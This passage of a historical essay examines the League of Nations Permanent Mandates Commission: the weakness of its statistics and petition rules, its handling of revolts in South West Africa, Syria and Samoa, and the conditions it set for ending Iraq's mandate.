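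The answers from Ruanda-Urundi were close to useless at first. Belgium admitted in its first report that attempts to count the population had produced "fragmentary or purely fanciful" results. It put the population at 3 million in 1921, 4 million in 1922, 3 million again in 1923 and 5 million from 1924 to 1927, then 3.75 million in 1928. Famine struck Ruanda in 1928 and 1929, but nobody could have calculated the death toll from these figures. Belgium also described infant mortality as "very high" in 1921 and as lower than Europe's in 1927.

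France estimated in 1924 that the French Cameroons had 2,771,132 inhabitants, a falsely precise figure. Two years later it cut the total by about a third, to 1,877,113, and conceded that the earlier estimates had been completely wrong. Accurate counts were hard to get because administrators often worked alone in districts of several thousand square kilometres, and villagers suspected that a count would lead to taxes, forced labour or conscription. The chiefs on whom administrators relied had an interest in reporting low numbers, because their obligations depended on the count.

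Rappard complained in June 1930 about the lack of population statistics in the report on Syria. De Caix told him that any figures would have been "more or less imaginary". He read out an inspector's finding that the registry in Aleppo, one of the country's largest cities, had recorded no births in 1929 by 20 September. The Commission could only ask for fuller figures in future. Anker later calculated that the French had registered barely one death in seven in the early years of the mandate.

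Better statistics did not necessarily help. In the Pacific islands under Japan, censuses and police registers showed that the native population had barely grown, from 48,505 in 1920 to 50,868 in 1938, and that on the island of Yap it had fallen. Over the same period the number of Japanese rose from 3,671 to 70,141, and by 1935 they outnumbered the islanders. The Commission raised this stagnation after nine of its sessions, but it could not require Japan to act.

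### Petitions

Smuts's plan had included a right of appeal, which Article 22 left out. The Council partly restored it in January 1923 with rules for petitions. The main rules all reflected the aim, as Anker described it, of letting people state their grievances without weakening the authority of the mandatory.

| Rule | Reason | Effect on complainants |
|---|---|---|
| Inhabitants had to send petitions through the mandatory | To protect its authority and let it reply | The government knew who had complained before the Commission did |
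| The chairman screened petitions from outside the territory | To stop trivial or malicious complaints | One man could reject a petition, though he had to report this to the Commission |
| No complaint could conflict with the Covenant or the mandate | The Commission had to apply the mandates, not reconsider them | Nobody could use a petition to challenge the mandate itself |
| No anonymous petitions | To discourage slander | People who feared reprisals had to sign or keep quiet |
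| No repetition of a recent petition without important new information | To avoid examining the same case twice | A long-standing grievance needed fresh evidence |
| No disputes that a court could decide, and no appeals from court rulings | The Commission was not a court | Complainants depended on courts in the territory, often ones the mandatory had set up |

The ban on petitions that challenged the mandate itself probably did the most damage. Petitioners could complain that the mandatory power had broken the mandate's terms, but not that the terms were unjust. This excluded the General Syrian Congress's objection to having any mandatory power, and Arab objections to the Jewish national home in Palestine.

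The rule on sending petitions through the mandatory caused delays as well as fear. In August 1929 Ahmed Muktar el Kabbani, of Beirut, wrote to the League to complain that the Lebanese government was paying pensions in paper money. The League's Secretariat sent the petition back and told him to submit it through the French. The following April he reported that he had done so, but in late June the Commission still did not have it. De Caix, who had the petition and the French comments on it, called the matter a question of detail and agreed to forward both after slightly changing the form of the reply. The rules allowed a mandatory six months to comment, so the French may not have been late.

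Outsiders could send petitions straight to Geneva. In November 1929 the Anti-Slavery and Aborigines Protection Society, a London organisation, petitioned about the treatment of Bushmen in South West Africa. South Africa had its written comments ready eight weeks later. Such societies gave people who could not write, or did not dare to, a way to reach the League, but only if someone in London took up their case.

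The Commission often decided even admissible petitions on the word of the accused government. In 1929, two Syrian nationalists alleged that the French had forced villagers in the Alaouite region to build a road. De Caix asked the region's governor, whose competence and honesty he considered well known. Based on the governor's reply, he told the Commission that villages refusing to work had not been punished. Neither the villagers nor the petitioners were present to respond.

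### Visits, hearings and the dispute of 1926

The Commission could not conduct its own investigations. At the first League Assembly in 1920, Haiti's delegate had proposed that each mandatory send an annual mission, drawn if possible from its parliament, to question the inhabitants and report to the Council. The League did not adopt the proposal.

The question of a visit came up again in 1925, when the executive of the Palestine Arab Congress sent a petition and suggested one. Palacios found the official explanations inadequate and proposed that the Commission consider going. Theodoli saw no objection in principle. Rappard said that his own visit to Palestine had entirely changed his view, but he feared that a formal proposal would cause an explosion of feeling. Van Rees thought that an inquiry would inevitably spread to the whole of British policy. Lugard objected that an inquiry would put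 the mandatory in the position of a defendant and damage its prestige.

The Commission could not agree. It told the Council that it doubted whether it could make an adequate recommendation from written documents and the questioning of British officials alone. The Council's rapporteur replied that it should give its best judgment on the information it had. The Council sent commissions to mandated territories in exceptional cases, such as the dispute over the Wailing Wall in Jerusalem in 1930, but most of these concerned frontiers or quarrels with a neighbouring state. Anker, who joined the Mandates Section in 1931, generally defended the Commission's sources of information, but accepted that in exceptional situations it could work only "within certain limits" without more direct evidence.

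In 1926 the Commission tried to get more information in two other ways. It drew up the new list of more than a hundred questions. It also suggested to the Council that the Commission might sometimes have to hear petitioners in person, because it could not always tell from the papers whether a complaint was well founded.

The mandatories resisted both the new list and the hearings. Austen Chamberlain, the British foreign secretary, told the Council that the list was far more inquisitorial than the old one and suggested that the Commission was exceeding its authority. The mandatories would not accept the list as binding, so it remained a statement of what the Commission wished to know. They unanimously opposed hearings, saying that if a petitioner and an official argued in front of the Commission, it would become a court, which would weaken the mandatories' authority and encourage people who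 wanted disorder more than reform. They added that even countries with a regulated right of petition did not usually let petitioners appear in person.

The argument about disorder had some basis, because many petitioners did want to end the mandatory's rule. But it would apply to almost any effective complaint against a government. The mandatories also had a clear interest in the result, and Britain, France and Japan had permanent seats on the Council. In March 1927 the Council agreed with them and kept the existing procedure, but did not rule out exceptions in particular cases. Members of the Commission could still meet petitioners privately, as individuals.

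The Commission could only give advice, and only to the Council, which normally needed unanimity to act. A mandatory power without a seat on the Council could attend when the Council discussed its territory.

### Publicity

Pedersen argues that the Commission's power lay in publicity. As she explained to Shenk, the Allies had expected the reports and meetings in Geneva to show the world how well they governed, but the same procedure also gave their critics an audience. When people in South West Africa, Syria and Samoa rose against their mandatories, the League had to examine the revolts, which publicized the rebels' grievances. Governments found that they could win a war in a territory and still lose the diplomatic argument. In time, she argues, some of them concluded that staying was not worthwhile.

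Although governments could have answered the questionnaire vaguely, they fought hard over its wording because each question meant they were being asked to justify their conduct as mandatories in a record that foreign governments and newspapers could read. Germany used that record against its former enemies.

Pedersen largely accepts the objection that talk in Geneva changed little in the territories. She told the Toynbee Prize Foundation that mandates were not as a rule governed better than colonies, or even differently, but that the system changed the international standing of empire. Ralph Bunche, an American political scientist who later became a senior United Nations official, compared French Togoland with the neighbouring French colony of Dahomey in the early 1930s and found only modest differences.

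The Commission had some practical successes. After it objected in 1922 that the border between Tanganyika and Ruanda-Urundi harmed the inhabitants, Britain and Belgium moved the border. It also obtained better treatment for Chinese labourers on Nauru and criticised a decree in the French mandates in Africa that France later repealed. Anker chose these examples as evidence that supervision worked, but the decree concerned equal trading rights for foreigners, and none of the changes gave the inhabitants more say in their own government.

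How far publicity weakened the empires is harder to establish. Pedersen thinks they lost the argument for their legitimacy in the League's time, but adds that it took another world war and many anti-colonial struggles before the lesson was learned. Nobody can measure the Commission's share among causes that large. Publicity also depended on governments allowing it. The full Assembly discussed the Commission's reports until 1934, but after Germany left the League only the Council reviewed them, and the press had much less to report.

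## Three revolts that tested the supervision, 1922 to 1930

In its first ten years, the Commission had to judge three large movements against mandatory rule. South African forces crushed the Bondelswarts of South West Africa in 1922, France fought a revolt in Syria from 1925 to 1927, and most Samoans stopped cooperating with New Zealand in the late 1920s. The Commission relied mainly on what the three governments told it and gave none of their opponents a formal hearing.

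### South West Africa: the Bondelswarts

The Bondelswarts were a small people of herders and hunters in the dry south of the territory. They had fought the Germans in the 1900s and lost land to them. In 1921 the South African administrator, Gysbert Hofmeyr, began to enforce an old tax on hunting dogs and raised it sixfold. According to Financial Mail's *Bondelswarts* (2022), he complained of the "vast numbers of dogs" used for hunting by people who should have been doing "honest labour". Those who needed cash for the tax had to earn it from white farmers. The authorities brought 140 prosecutions over the tax, and more than 100 ended in penalties.

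*High Treason* (Gordon, 2022) describes other laws that caused resentment. Under a vagrancy law the police could arrest any African without visible lawful means of support, which the government set at ten cattle or fifty smaller animals. White farmers could keep their own branding irons, but the administration held everyone else's. The government also refused to recognise Jacobus Christian, whom the Bondelswarts accepted as their chief.

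In April 1922 Abraham Morris, who had led guerrillas against the Germans, returned from exile without permission. When the police tried to arrest him, a group of Bondelswarts stopped them, and Christian refused to hand him over. In *The Bondelswarts Rebellion of 1922*, Lewis (1978) calls the attempted arrest and the bungled negotiations after it the last straw.

Hofmeyr, a civil servant, appointed himself commander-in-chief and sent some 400 men with machine guns and artillery. Smuts, the prime minister, added two aircraft. On 29 May the aircraft bombed and machine-gunned livestock at Guruchas and killed two children hiding among the cattle, as The Namibian recounts. In less than two weeks the government's forces killed more than 115 men, women and children and lost two men. Morris died at the end of the fighting. Hofmeyr defended the attack by saying that nearly every responsible white person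 had expected a general rising. Smuts told parliament that Morris had tried to attack the town of Warmbad.

The news reached London within weeks, and in July a member of the House of Commons asked about an aircraft that had dropped forty bombs and fired 2,000 rounds at a party of 500 people. Winston Churchill, the colonial secretary, answered that South Africa held the mandate (Hansard, 1922). In September Haiti's delegate, Dantès Bellegarde, denounced the killings in the League's Assembly. South Africa's delegate, Sir Edgar Walton, promised a full and impartial inquiry, and the Assembly asked the Commission to consider the matter at its next session.

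Smuts gave the inquiry to three members of South Africa's new Native Affairs Commission. Two of them, A. W. Roberts and C. T. Loram, found many Bondelswarts living at the "extreme edge of destitution" and criticised the administration. The third, General Lemmer, dissented and called the Bondelswarts "temperamentally lazy". According to a press cable of April 1923 in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past, the inquiry found that the Bondelswarts had fought in the mistaken belief that the administration meant to destroy them, and that the administration should have called on them to surrender before bombing them. Smuts sent the findings to Geneva without saying whether he accepted them.

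The League of Nations' *Minutes of the Third Session* (1923) show how much this hampered the Commission. Lugard pointed out that all the officials responsible still held their posts. Smuts sent Major J. F. Herbst as a witness. Herbst was secretary of the territory's administration and had taken part in the suppression. When the Anti-Slavery Society offered evidence, the Commission gave it five days to send written information. Paul Beau, the French member, warned that precise information was hard to get from natives and that missionaries tended to take their side.

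According to Gordon, Herbst avoided or ignored several questions, including who had fired the first shots, and the members did not press him. A court had tried Christian for treason only weeks earlier and heard sworn testimony about the events, but nobody used that testimony in Geneva.

The members then quarrelled over their report. Theodoli, the chairman, argued that under a mandate the natives' interests came first, and that whites' interests counted only in relation to protecting the natives. He concluded that the administration had pursued "a policy of force" for the benefit of the colonists. Orts replied that neither the Covenant nor the mandate ranked the two groups this way, and that South Africa could fairly ask where the Commission had found such a rule. Lugard wanted to cut detailed criticism on points that South Africans themselves disputed. The Portuguese member, Freire d'Andrade,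 thought that excessive severity was "not proved" and that the grievances were too slight to justify rebellion. Theodoli left before the session ended, citing fatigue but insisting that the disagreement was about substance. The others attached his statement to the report.

Even after this toning down, the Commission's report was severe. As Gordon summarises it, the Commission blamed the tax, the vagrancy and branding laws, and distrust between the races. It found that Hofmeyr had exaggerated the danger, that he could have prevented the revolt by intervening in time, and that the suppression had been too harsh. By commanding the troops himself, he had also left the Bondelswarts with no higher official to appeal to.

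But the Commission sided with him on the decision to use force. It said that once fighting had become inevitable, the administration had "acted wisely in taking prompt and effective steps" to uphold its authority. *The Bombardment of Damascus*, an article by the American international law scholar Wright (1926), includes the quotation.

After reading a draft of the report, Herbst asked to speak again and pleaded that severe criticism of Hofmeyr would lower his standing with both whites and natives and make the territory almost impossible to govern. Walton protested that the report would make the natives "more difficult to manage". In December 1923 the Council blamed the trouble on harsh German rule and the unsettling sight of a war between white nations, and deplored a lack of understanding "on both sides".

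Little changed for the Bondelswarts. Herbst, who had himself been promoted to head South Africa's native affairs department, opposed even transferring the officials involved, preferring to "let sleeping dogs lie". He told the Commission that the survivors needed little aid, that the men should find work, and that they had the best land in the area. But Denys Reitz, a friend of Smuts who visited in 1925, found it hard to understand how anyone could live there.

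The affair had more effect on the League. In her interview with Shenk, Pedersen says that the outcry and hard work by League officials finally forced the imperial powers to begin reporting to Geneva. In *A World Made Safe for Empire*, a review of Pedersen's book, Greenberg adds that Smuts was astonished when a body he had helped create condemned white settlers' treatment of Africans.

### Syria: the revolt and the Rome session

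The Syrian revolt began in July 1925 among the Druze, a religious community with its own mountain district in the south. Captain Gabriel Carbillet, the French officer governing the district, had forced people to build roads and pushed aside the leading families. When Druze leaders complained, General Maurice Sarrail, the high commissioner, invited several of them to Damascus and arrested them. Sultan al-Atrash, who had stayed away, led a rising against the French. The revolt soon spread to nationalists in Damascus and elsewhere who wanted independence.

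Rebels entered Damascus in October, and French forces shelled and bombed the city for two days. According to Wright, Sarrail reported 137 dead, including French soldiers and Armenians killed by the rebels, while Arabs in the city at first estimated 5,000 or more. The French bombarded Damascus again in May 1926. Historians commonly estimate that 6,000 or more Syrians died in the whole revolt.

A revolt in an ordinary colony would probably not have come before the League. Wright notes that League members had faced insurrections in Ireland, Morocco and elsewhere. He adds that the Covenant's general provisions excluded political matters that did not affect international relations, and that its procedure for disputes with non-members applied only to states. Article 22 gave the League a separate responsibility for mandated territories.

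Petitions about the bombardment arrived while the Commission was meeting in Geneva that autumn, and Time's *France Syrian Scandal* reported that the Commission asked France for official comment on them. The French annual report covered only the calmer period before the revolt, so the Commission judged it insufficient and wanted a full account of the disturbances. It therefore postponed its review of Syria to an extraordinary session in February 1926, according to the League of Nations' report to the Council, *Permanent Mandates Commission* (1925).

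That session took place in Rome. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency reported that a petition from a Syrian and Palestinian committee demanded that France abandon the mandate. De Caix, who had designed much of French policy in Syria, represented France and faced sharp questioning. The Commission did not think it could send its own mission to Damascus, but Wright notes that it could recommend that the Council send one.

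In its report the Commission criticised the earlier French administration, particularly its lack of continuity. France had appointed five high commissioners between 1919 and 1925, not counting acting ones, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Report of Permanent Mandates Commission on Syrian Situation Published* (1926). The criticism implied that the remedy was steadier French rule. Some international lawyers thought that France should lose the mandate, but the League upheld it. That March the Council accepted Chamberlain's proposal to postpone its reply to the petition until a later meeting, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *League Council Postpones Reply to Petition of Syrio-palestine Congress* (1926).

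The French government had already replaced Sarrail with a civilian, Henry de Jouvenel, before the Rome session. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency reported that when de Jouvenel later appeared before the Commission, its members accused him of demanding unconditional surrender despite repeated peace offers from the rebels, contrary to the Council's instructions. They also accused the French of censoring the Commission's critical Rome report, and said there was no justification for the May bombardment, which had allegedly killed 600 people and destroyed 1,000 buildings.

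French forces regained control by 1927. In 1928 France allowed elections for an assembly to write a constitution, and in June 1930 the next high commissioner, Henri Ponsot, came to Geneva to explain the basic law he had issued for Syria. The cost of the war probably did more than the Commission's criticism to bring about these concessions, which left the mandate in place.

### Western Samoa: the Mau

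New Zealand had occupied Western Samoa for four years when the steamship *Talune* arrived from Auckland in November 1918 with influenza on board. Officials let the passengers land, and the epidemic killed about 8,500 people, more than a fifth of the population. The governor of neighbouring American Samoa imposed a strict quarantine, and nobody there died of influenza. A New Zealand inquiry in 1919 found that the administration in Western Samoa had been neglectful and had shown poor judgement.

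The epidemic came two years before the Council approved the mandate, but many Samoans did not forgive it. General George Richardson, who became administrator in 1923, gave them more grievances. He wanted to divide customary land into individual plots, restricted ceremonial exchanges and travel, and used a law that let him banish chiefs and take away their titles. In 1926 and 1927 opposition grew into the Mau, a movement whose name means a firmly held opinion and whose slogan was "Samoa for the Samoans".

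Olaf Nelson, one of its leaders, was the son of a Swedish trader and a high-ranking Samoan mother. He was among the richest men in the islands and the main dealer in copra, the dried coconut that Samoa exported. New Zealand classed him as a European. Pedersen told Shenk that Nelson rejected the idea that the government had to treat Europeans and Samoans differently and argued that Samoans were perfectly capable of running their own administration. In 1919 Massey, New Zealand's prime minister, had told the peace conference much the same about Samoans' local government.

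Mau supporters refused to pay taxes, boycotted officials and set up their own unarmed police. A New Zealand royal commission sided with Richardson in 1927. In January 1928 the government exiled Nelson for five years and two other residents of European status for two years. It then sent two warships and arrested about 400 Mau supporters, but soon released them.

Nelson took the case to Geneva that year. About 90 per cent of Samoan men had signed petitions for self-government, which showed a population's wishes much more clearly than the King-Crane petitions from Syria. The Commission refused to hear Nelson, in line with the Council's 1927 decision not to hear petitioners, but it did hear Richardson, who had come to help present New Zealand's case.

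The Commission then backed New Zealand and condemned Nelson, accusing him of stirring up an otherwise contented people for his own ends. The suspicion had some basis, because Richardson's government had started to market copra in competition with traders like Nelson. But a trader's interests don't explain why nine men in ten signed. Pedersen describes the Commission as colluding with New Zealand to portray Nelson as a schemer, and calls his treatment one of the most shameful episodes in the system's history. She says the Commission's members sincerely believed that the Samoans needed "protection and not rights".

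On 28 December 1929 the Mau marched through Apia, the capital, to welcome back one of the exiles. When the police tried to arrest a wanted man in the procession, a fight broke out and the police opened fire. They killed at least eight Samoans, or eleven by some counts, including the high chief Tupua Tamasese Lealofi, who had been trying to calm the crowd. One constable also died. New Zealand banned the Mau and sent marines to hunt its men through the bush, so Samoan women took over the movement.

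The petitions to the League continued, which by Pedersen's account bewildered the Commission's members. Samoa was not on the agenda of the regular session in June 1930, nearly six months after the shootings. Nelson came home in 1933, but New Zealand soon imprisoned him and exiled him again. The policy changed only after New Zealand's voters elected a Labour government in 1935. The new government let Nelson return and recognised the Mau.

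### Criticism of methods, and the limits of consent

The Commission criticised South Africa and France but backed New Zealand. The scale of the killing explains part of the difference. When the Commission condemned Nelson in 1928, New Zealand had exiled and arrested people, but the shootings in Apia were still more than a year away. The Commission also had little evidence of its own, and it tended to be as critical as the mandatory's own investigators and press had already been. Two of South Africa's three investigators had blamed the administration, and Lugard called it an "incontrovertible fact" that their report was adverse. French newspapers had attacked Sarrail, and France had removed him. New Zealand's royal commission had cleared Richardson.

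The Permanent Mandates Commission did not accept in any of the three cases that a people could reject its guardian. Its ban on petitions against the mandate itself excluded the main demand of the Syrian nationalists and much of what the Samoans wanted. Even Theodoli, the harshest critic of South Africa in 1923, based his criticism on the guardian's duty to put the natives' interests first. He did not suggest that the Bondelswarts should have any say in who governed them.

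The Commission supported authority partly for legal reasons. It had to apply the mandates, which required the mandatory to govern. In the appeal over Christian's conviction, a South African judge held that a mandatory had a duty "to suppress all disturbances" because it was responsible for law and order. Wright thought the Commission's opinion on the Bondelswarts was similar.

Members also thought order had to come before freedom. In the League of Nations' *Report on the Work of the Third Session of the Commission* (1923), the Commission called maintaining order "the first duty of the Governor" and a necessary condition for the full development of all freedom. It was discussing quarrels between rival missionaries, but the principle applied to revolts as well. Yet the dog tax and Carbillet's forced labour had helped cause the disorder that the governments then had a duty to suppress.

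Caution over evidence favoured governments too. Van Rees argued in 1923 that if the Commission could not settle the doubtful points, it should not make seriously unfavourable criticism. The accused government supplied most of the evidence, so under this rule it could benefit from leaving a question unanswered. The rule would be sensible for a court that could call witnesses from both sides. Theodoli had told the same session that the Commission's advice was meant to help the mandatories, not to expose their failings to hostile public criticism.

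Officials often treated resistance as further proof that a people needed a guardian. Smuts told parliament that the Bondelswarts had no "substantial grievances" and were people "with simple minds" who misunderstood and exaggerated things until they rebelled. Herbst said natives brooded over their grievances until they became obsessed. Hofmeyr partly blamed outside agitators, as the Commission later blamed Nelson. Officials could therefore take silence as contentment and protest as immaturity or manipulation, so that neither counted as a reasoned wish for self-government. Pedersen similarly concludes from Samoa that a commitment to protect people can turn into an effort to keep them powerless enough to need protection.

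Roberts and Loram took a different view, describing the Bondelswarts as "a people growing in the human quality of understanding", and the Commission's draft report approved of the phrase. Herbst nevertheless told the Commission that self-administration was impractical because the Germans had broken up the tribes of the south, although the Bondelswarts still had a chief and a council. In Samoa the Mau organised its own police and kept up a boycott across the islands for years. This was evidence for Nelson's claim that Samoans could run an administration, but New Zealand treated it as sedition.

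## How the Middle Eastern mandates ended, 1929 to 1948

Article 22 promised the former Ottoman territories that tutelage would last only until they could "stand alone", but it did not specify who would decide that or by what test. The League had to answer both questions after 1929, when Britain announced that it would propose Iraq for League membership in 1932. Britain regarded admission as the only legal way to end the mandate. Iraq became the only mandated territory that the League itself agreed to release. France and Britain left the other Middle Eastern territories after the Second World War, and Britain left Palestine during a civil war.

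### Why Britain wanted to leave Iraq

Iraqi nationalists objected to British control even after Britain replaced the draft mandate with a treaty. Norman Bentwich, the British attorney-general of Palestine at the time, described Iraq as "in a hurry to be fully emancipated" in *The Development of the A Mandates 1928-1930* (1931). When the League Council awarded the northern province of Mosul to Iraq in 1925, it required the treaty with Britain to run for 25 years unless Iraq joined the League sooner, which gave Iraqis a strong reason to press for early membership.

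In 1927 Britain promised to support Iraq's admission to the League of Nations in 1932 if the country made satisfactory progress. This did not satisfy the nationalists, and defence talks the next year led to a public outcry against conscription. In 1929 Britain's new Labour government dropped the condition and said it would recommend admission.

Britain also wanted to save money. The revolt of 1920 had cost it about £40 million, and since then it had relied on aircraft to control Iraq cheaply. By 1930 it could keep most of what it valued there without a mandate. A treaty of alliance signed that June, to take effect when Iraq joined the League, allowed Britain to keep air bases near Basra and west of the Euphrates for 25 years and to move troops and supplies across the country. Iraq would employ only British military instructors. It would legally own the railways, but a board with equal numbers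 of British and Iraqi directors would run them.

British oil interests rested on a separate agreement with the Iraq Petroleum Company, which was registered in Britain and had British, Dutch, French and American owners. The company promised Iraq at least £400,000 a year. *The Termination of the A Mandates* (Bentwich, 1933) compared Britain's military position in independent Iraq to a medieval suzerain's position in a client state. Britain would no longer have to answer the Commission's questions every year.

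### The conditions of June 1931

In January 1930 the Council asked the Commission what general conditions a territory should meet before its mandate ended. The Commission was reluctant to write general rules while a particular case was pending, and asked what the Council meant. A year later the Council confirmed that it wanted general conditions.

The League of Nations' *Minutes of the Twentieth Session* (1931) show that members disagreed about whose fitness they should test. Lugard asked whether "the inhabitants" meant the whole population, since communities in the same territory might be at different stages. Rappard gave the example of South West Africa, where he thought tens of thousands of whites could govern themselves but hundreds of thousands of blacks still needed tutelage. He argued that if a capable minority was enough to make a country ready, the League would be subordinating everyone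 else to that minority. Merlin replied that each territory was a single unit, and that freeing only some of its people would end in anarchy.

The Commission settled on five conditions, which had to apply to "the whole of the territory and its population":

- a settled government, and an administration able to run essential services;
- the ability to maintain territorial integrity and political independence;
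- the ability to keep the peace throughout the territory;
- enough money for the normal needs of government;
- laws and courts that would give equal and regular justice to all.

This was the first official list of what "standing alone" required. The Commission wrote it for any mandated territory, so in principle the people of Tanganyika or Samoa could qualify for independence too, although Article 22 had promised it only to the former Ottoman communities.

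The Commission introduced the list by saying that a country also needed enough civic responsibility to make its institutions work and ensure political liberty. But none of the five conditions required an elected government, and the Commission did not propose asking the inhabitants whether they wanted the mandate to end. Several members of the League would have struggled to meet the second condition, since small states often could not defend themselves against a large neighbour.

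The new state also had to give the League seven guarantees. It had to protect racial, linguistic and religious minorities, and allow freedom of conscience and the work of foreign missions. It had to honour the mandatory's financial obligations, all rights legally acquired under the mandate, and the international conventions that applied to the territory. The other two guarantees protected foreigners in the courts. Unless the League and the powers concerned agreed on an alternative, one of these two would restore the capitulations, the Ottoman arrangements that had let many foreigners answer to their own consuls. Bentwich thought it incongruous to restore this privilege just when the League had found a government capable of doing justice to everyone.

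Most of these guarantees served outsiders such as creditors, missionaries and companies with concessions. Some members of the Commission also wanted the new state to keep the open door, a policy of equal trading terms, permanently. Others objected that this would impair its independence, so the Commission recommended the policy only for a transitional period and only if other states offered the same terms in return.

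The members largely agreed on who should apply the test. Van Rees, Lugard and Count de Penha Garcia, the Portuguese member, each wrote a paper on ending mandates, and all three gave great weight to the mandatory's opinion. Bentwich reports Van Rees's view that the Council could end a mandate only if the mandatory asked it to. Under that rule, a people that thought itself ready could not start the process, and a mandatory that wanted to stay could do so by not asking.

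### Britain's evidence

In Iraq, the guardian itself wanted the mandate to end. Britain submitted a special report on Iraq's progress since 1920 and sent Sir Francis Humphrys, its high commissioner in Baghdad, to convince the Commission that the country was ready for independence.

The report's main evidence was that Iraqis had replaced foreigners in the administration. The number of British officers senior enough to have their appointments published in the official gazette fell from 364 in 1920 to 148 in 1926 and 118 in 1931. Over the same period, the number of Indian officers fell from 2,035 to 36. The British staff who inspected the police had shrunk from 96 to 14. In 1930 the high commissioner commented on only 9 per cent of the 450 resolutions that Iraqi ministers sent him. Cabinets changed often, but this meant that 46 men had served as ministers.

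These figures show a real transfer of work, but mostly in the lower ranks. In 1931, a year before Britain proposed to withdraw, there were still four fifths as many senior British officers as in 1926. The share of resolutions on which Humphrys commented is hard to interpret. He might have had few objections because ministers governed well, or because they knew in advance what he would accept.

The Commission questioned Humphrys about the gaps. Ruppel pointed out that Iraq had recorded 1,025 murders in 1929, up from 700 the year before, and only ten death sentences. Humphrys answered that murders had fallen by 56 in 1930. Sakenobe, the Japanese member, noted that the army was still far short of the 15,000 men planned in 1921. Humphrys put its strength at about 10,000 and said that parliament preferred to spend money on roads and similar works. He added that the oil agreement had now paid for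 another battalion.

Orts asked whether Britain accepted responsibility for saying that Iraq could stand alone. The Commission could see that Iraq had a constitution, ministries and courts, he said, but it could not see whether the country had the public spirit to make them work, and only Britain had been close enough to judge. He explained that he was asking mainly because of the minorities.

Humphrys replied that in thirty years' experience of Muslim countries he had never found as much tolerance as in Iraq. If Iraq proved unworthy of the League's confidence, he said, "the moral responsibility must rest with His Majesty's Government". Orts said he was completely satisfied.

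Rappard was impressed by the pledge but not by Humphrys's reasons for optimism. Humphrys had said that Muslims, Christians and Jews had lived together in the same villages for centuries. Rappard thought Arab nationalism might change that. Humphrys had also argued that Iraq's rulers would sympathise with minorities because they had been a minority themselves under the Turks. Rappard answered that the history of the Balkans was hardly reassuring. Finally, Humphrys had argued that Assyrian Christians kept moving to Iraq from Turkey, Russia and Persia. Rappard said they might have come for British protection, and that Iraq might be a much worse home without it.

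There was no way to enforce Britain's pledge. Orts had suggested in 1929 that the former mandatory should remain responsible for a limited period and write guarantees for minorities into its treaty with Iraq. According to Bentwich, Britain did not adopt the idea, and the 1930 treaty stated that Britain's responsibilities would end "automatically and completely". Humphrys also opposed a proposal for a League representative to live in Iraq and watch over the minorities. He said it would infringe Iraqi sovereignty and encourage people to take every "real or imaginary grievance" to a foreigner who depended on interpreters. The mandatories had used similar arguments in 1926 against letting petitioners appear in Geneva.

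### The Kurdish and Assyrian petitions

The Kurds, a mainly Muslim people with their own language, numbered about half a million in Iraq. The Treaty of Sèvres, which the Allies imposed on the Ottoman government in 1920 but never put into effect, had provided for a possible Kurdish state. When the League gave Mosul to Iraq, it asked for Kurdish officials and recognition of the Kurdish language. The Iraqi government did part of this, but many Kurds wanted more, and some petitioned for a state of their own under League supervision. The Commission told the Council in November 1930 that nobody had promised them one, but it asked Britain to see that the Kurds received the autonomy the League had intended.

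In June 1931 Rappard reported on eight more Kurdish petitions, including one from Sheikh Mahmud, who had led several revolts. He wrote that he had never felt the weakness of the petition procedure more keenly than in this "jungle of assertions, denials and explanations". He could not establish who many of the petitioners were, and Britain had answered the petitions in convincing detail. He thought the Commission had to accept the British account because it could not investigate for itself.

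He did not think this settled the matter. He argued that Kurdish discontent was obviously real, had lasted through ten years in which Britain could restrain the Iraqi government, and was likely to spread once Britain left. On his proposal, the Commission asked the Council to pay close attention to the Kurds' uneasiness and to have Britain urge the Iraqi government to be tolerant.

The Assyrians were a smaller group, about 40,000 people by Bentwich's figure, and more exposed. Ottoman forces and Kurdish tribes had driven most of them from the mountains of south-eastern Turkey during the First World War. Britain had recruited many of their men into the Levies, a force under British officers that it used against Kurdish and Arab rebels. This gave the Assyrians work and protection but made many Iraqis see them as the occupier's soldiers.

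Hormuzd Rassam, who ran a committee in London for Iraq's non-Muslim minorities, wrote to the League in May 1931 about the arrest of several Christians. He feared that the arrests were the start of reprisals against people who had spoken up for the minorities, and that Britain would not intervene for fear that unrest would make Iraq look unready for independence. Van Rees doubted whether the letter counted as a petition, because it did not allege a breach of the mandate.

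The Commission returned to these fears that autumn. According to the League of Nations' *Minutes of the Twenty-First Session* (1931), Orts asked Humphrys about a list of 79 unpunished murders of Christians, which the Assyrian patriarch had given him. Humphrys confirmed that the list existed but said its latest case dated from 1926. He blamed most such murders on bandits from across the frontier. Orts then asked why all the minorities were afraid if they had always been treated so well.

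Humphrys did not believe that the Assyrians feared oppression. He attributed their anxiety to "mere material reasons", since 1,800 of them served in the Levies at good pay and most would lose their posts when the mandate ended. He also argued that they had no reason to expect worse treatment now because the Turks had treated them well. The loss of jobs was a real concern, but his second argument was plainly wrong about the refugees, who were in Iraq because they had fled Ottoman territory. Soon after the session, Assyrian leaders asked the League to help their people move to a country under a Western government, or to let them settle in French-ruled Syria.

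### The verdict

In June, Van Rees had proposed a way for the Commission to agree to the release without vouching for Iraq. He argued that only the mandatory knew enough to declare a country ready, so the Commission should say only that it had found no grounds for objecting. Penha Garcia had replied that many questions remained unanswered and that Britain had not even supplied figures for population change over ten years.

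The special report that the Commission adopted in November was close to what Van Rees wanted. It applied the five conditions one by one.

| Condition | Commission's reasoning | Finding on Iraq |
|---|---|---|
| Settled government | Britain said that Iraq had one, and the Commission had no information to justify a contrary opinion | Assumption accepted |
| Territorial integrity and independence | Iraq's own forces could not resist a foreign aggressor, but League membership and the British alliance would protect it | Met, if Iraq joined the League |
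| Public peace | Britain said that the army and police could cope with anything reasonably foreseeable, and the Commission had no information to the contrary | Assumption accepted |
| Finances | Present finances were sound, but lenders had not tested Iraq's credit and its currency was not yet in circulation | No reason to expect a shortage, if Iraq managed its revenue prudently |
| Equal justice | Iraq had laws and courts, though Britain agreed that they needed improvement | Met, if Iraq kept at least the guarantees of its 1931 judicial agreement with Britain |

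The Commission used the words "no information" for two of the five conditions and attached conditions or reservations to the other three. It nearly reversed the test on defence by judging Iraq able to stand alone because Britain and the League would help it.

Petitioners had sent the Commission a great deal of contrary information, but the Commission had no means of checking their claims and said openly that it had never observed conditions in Iraq for itself. It told the Council that without Humphrys's pledge it would have been "unable to contemplate" ending the mandate. Bentwich called the report a study in "the gentle art of passing responsibility".

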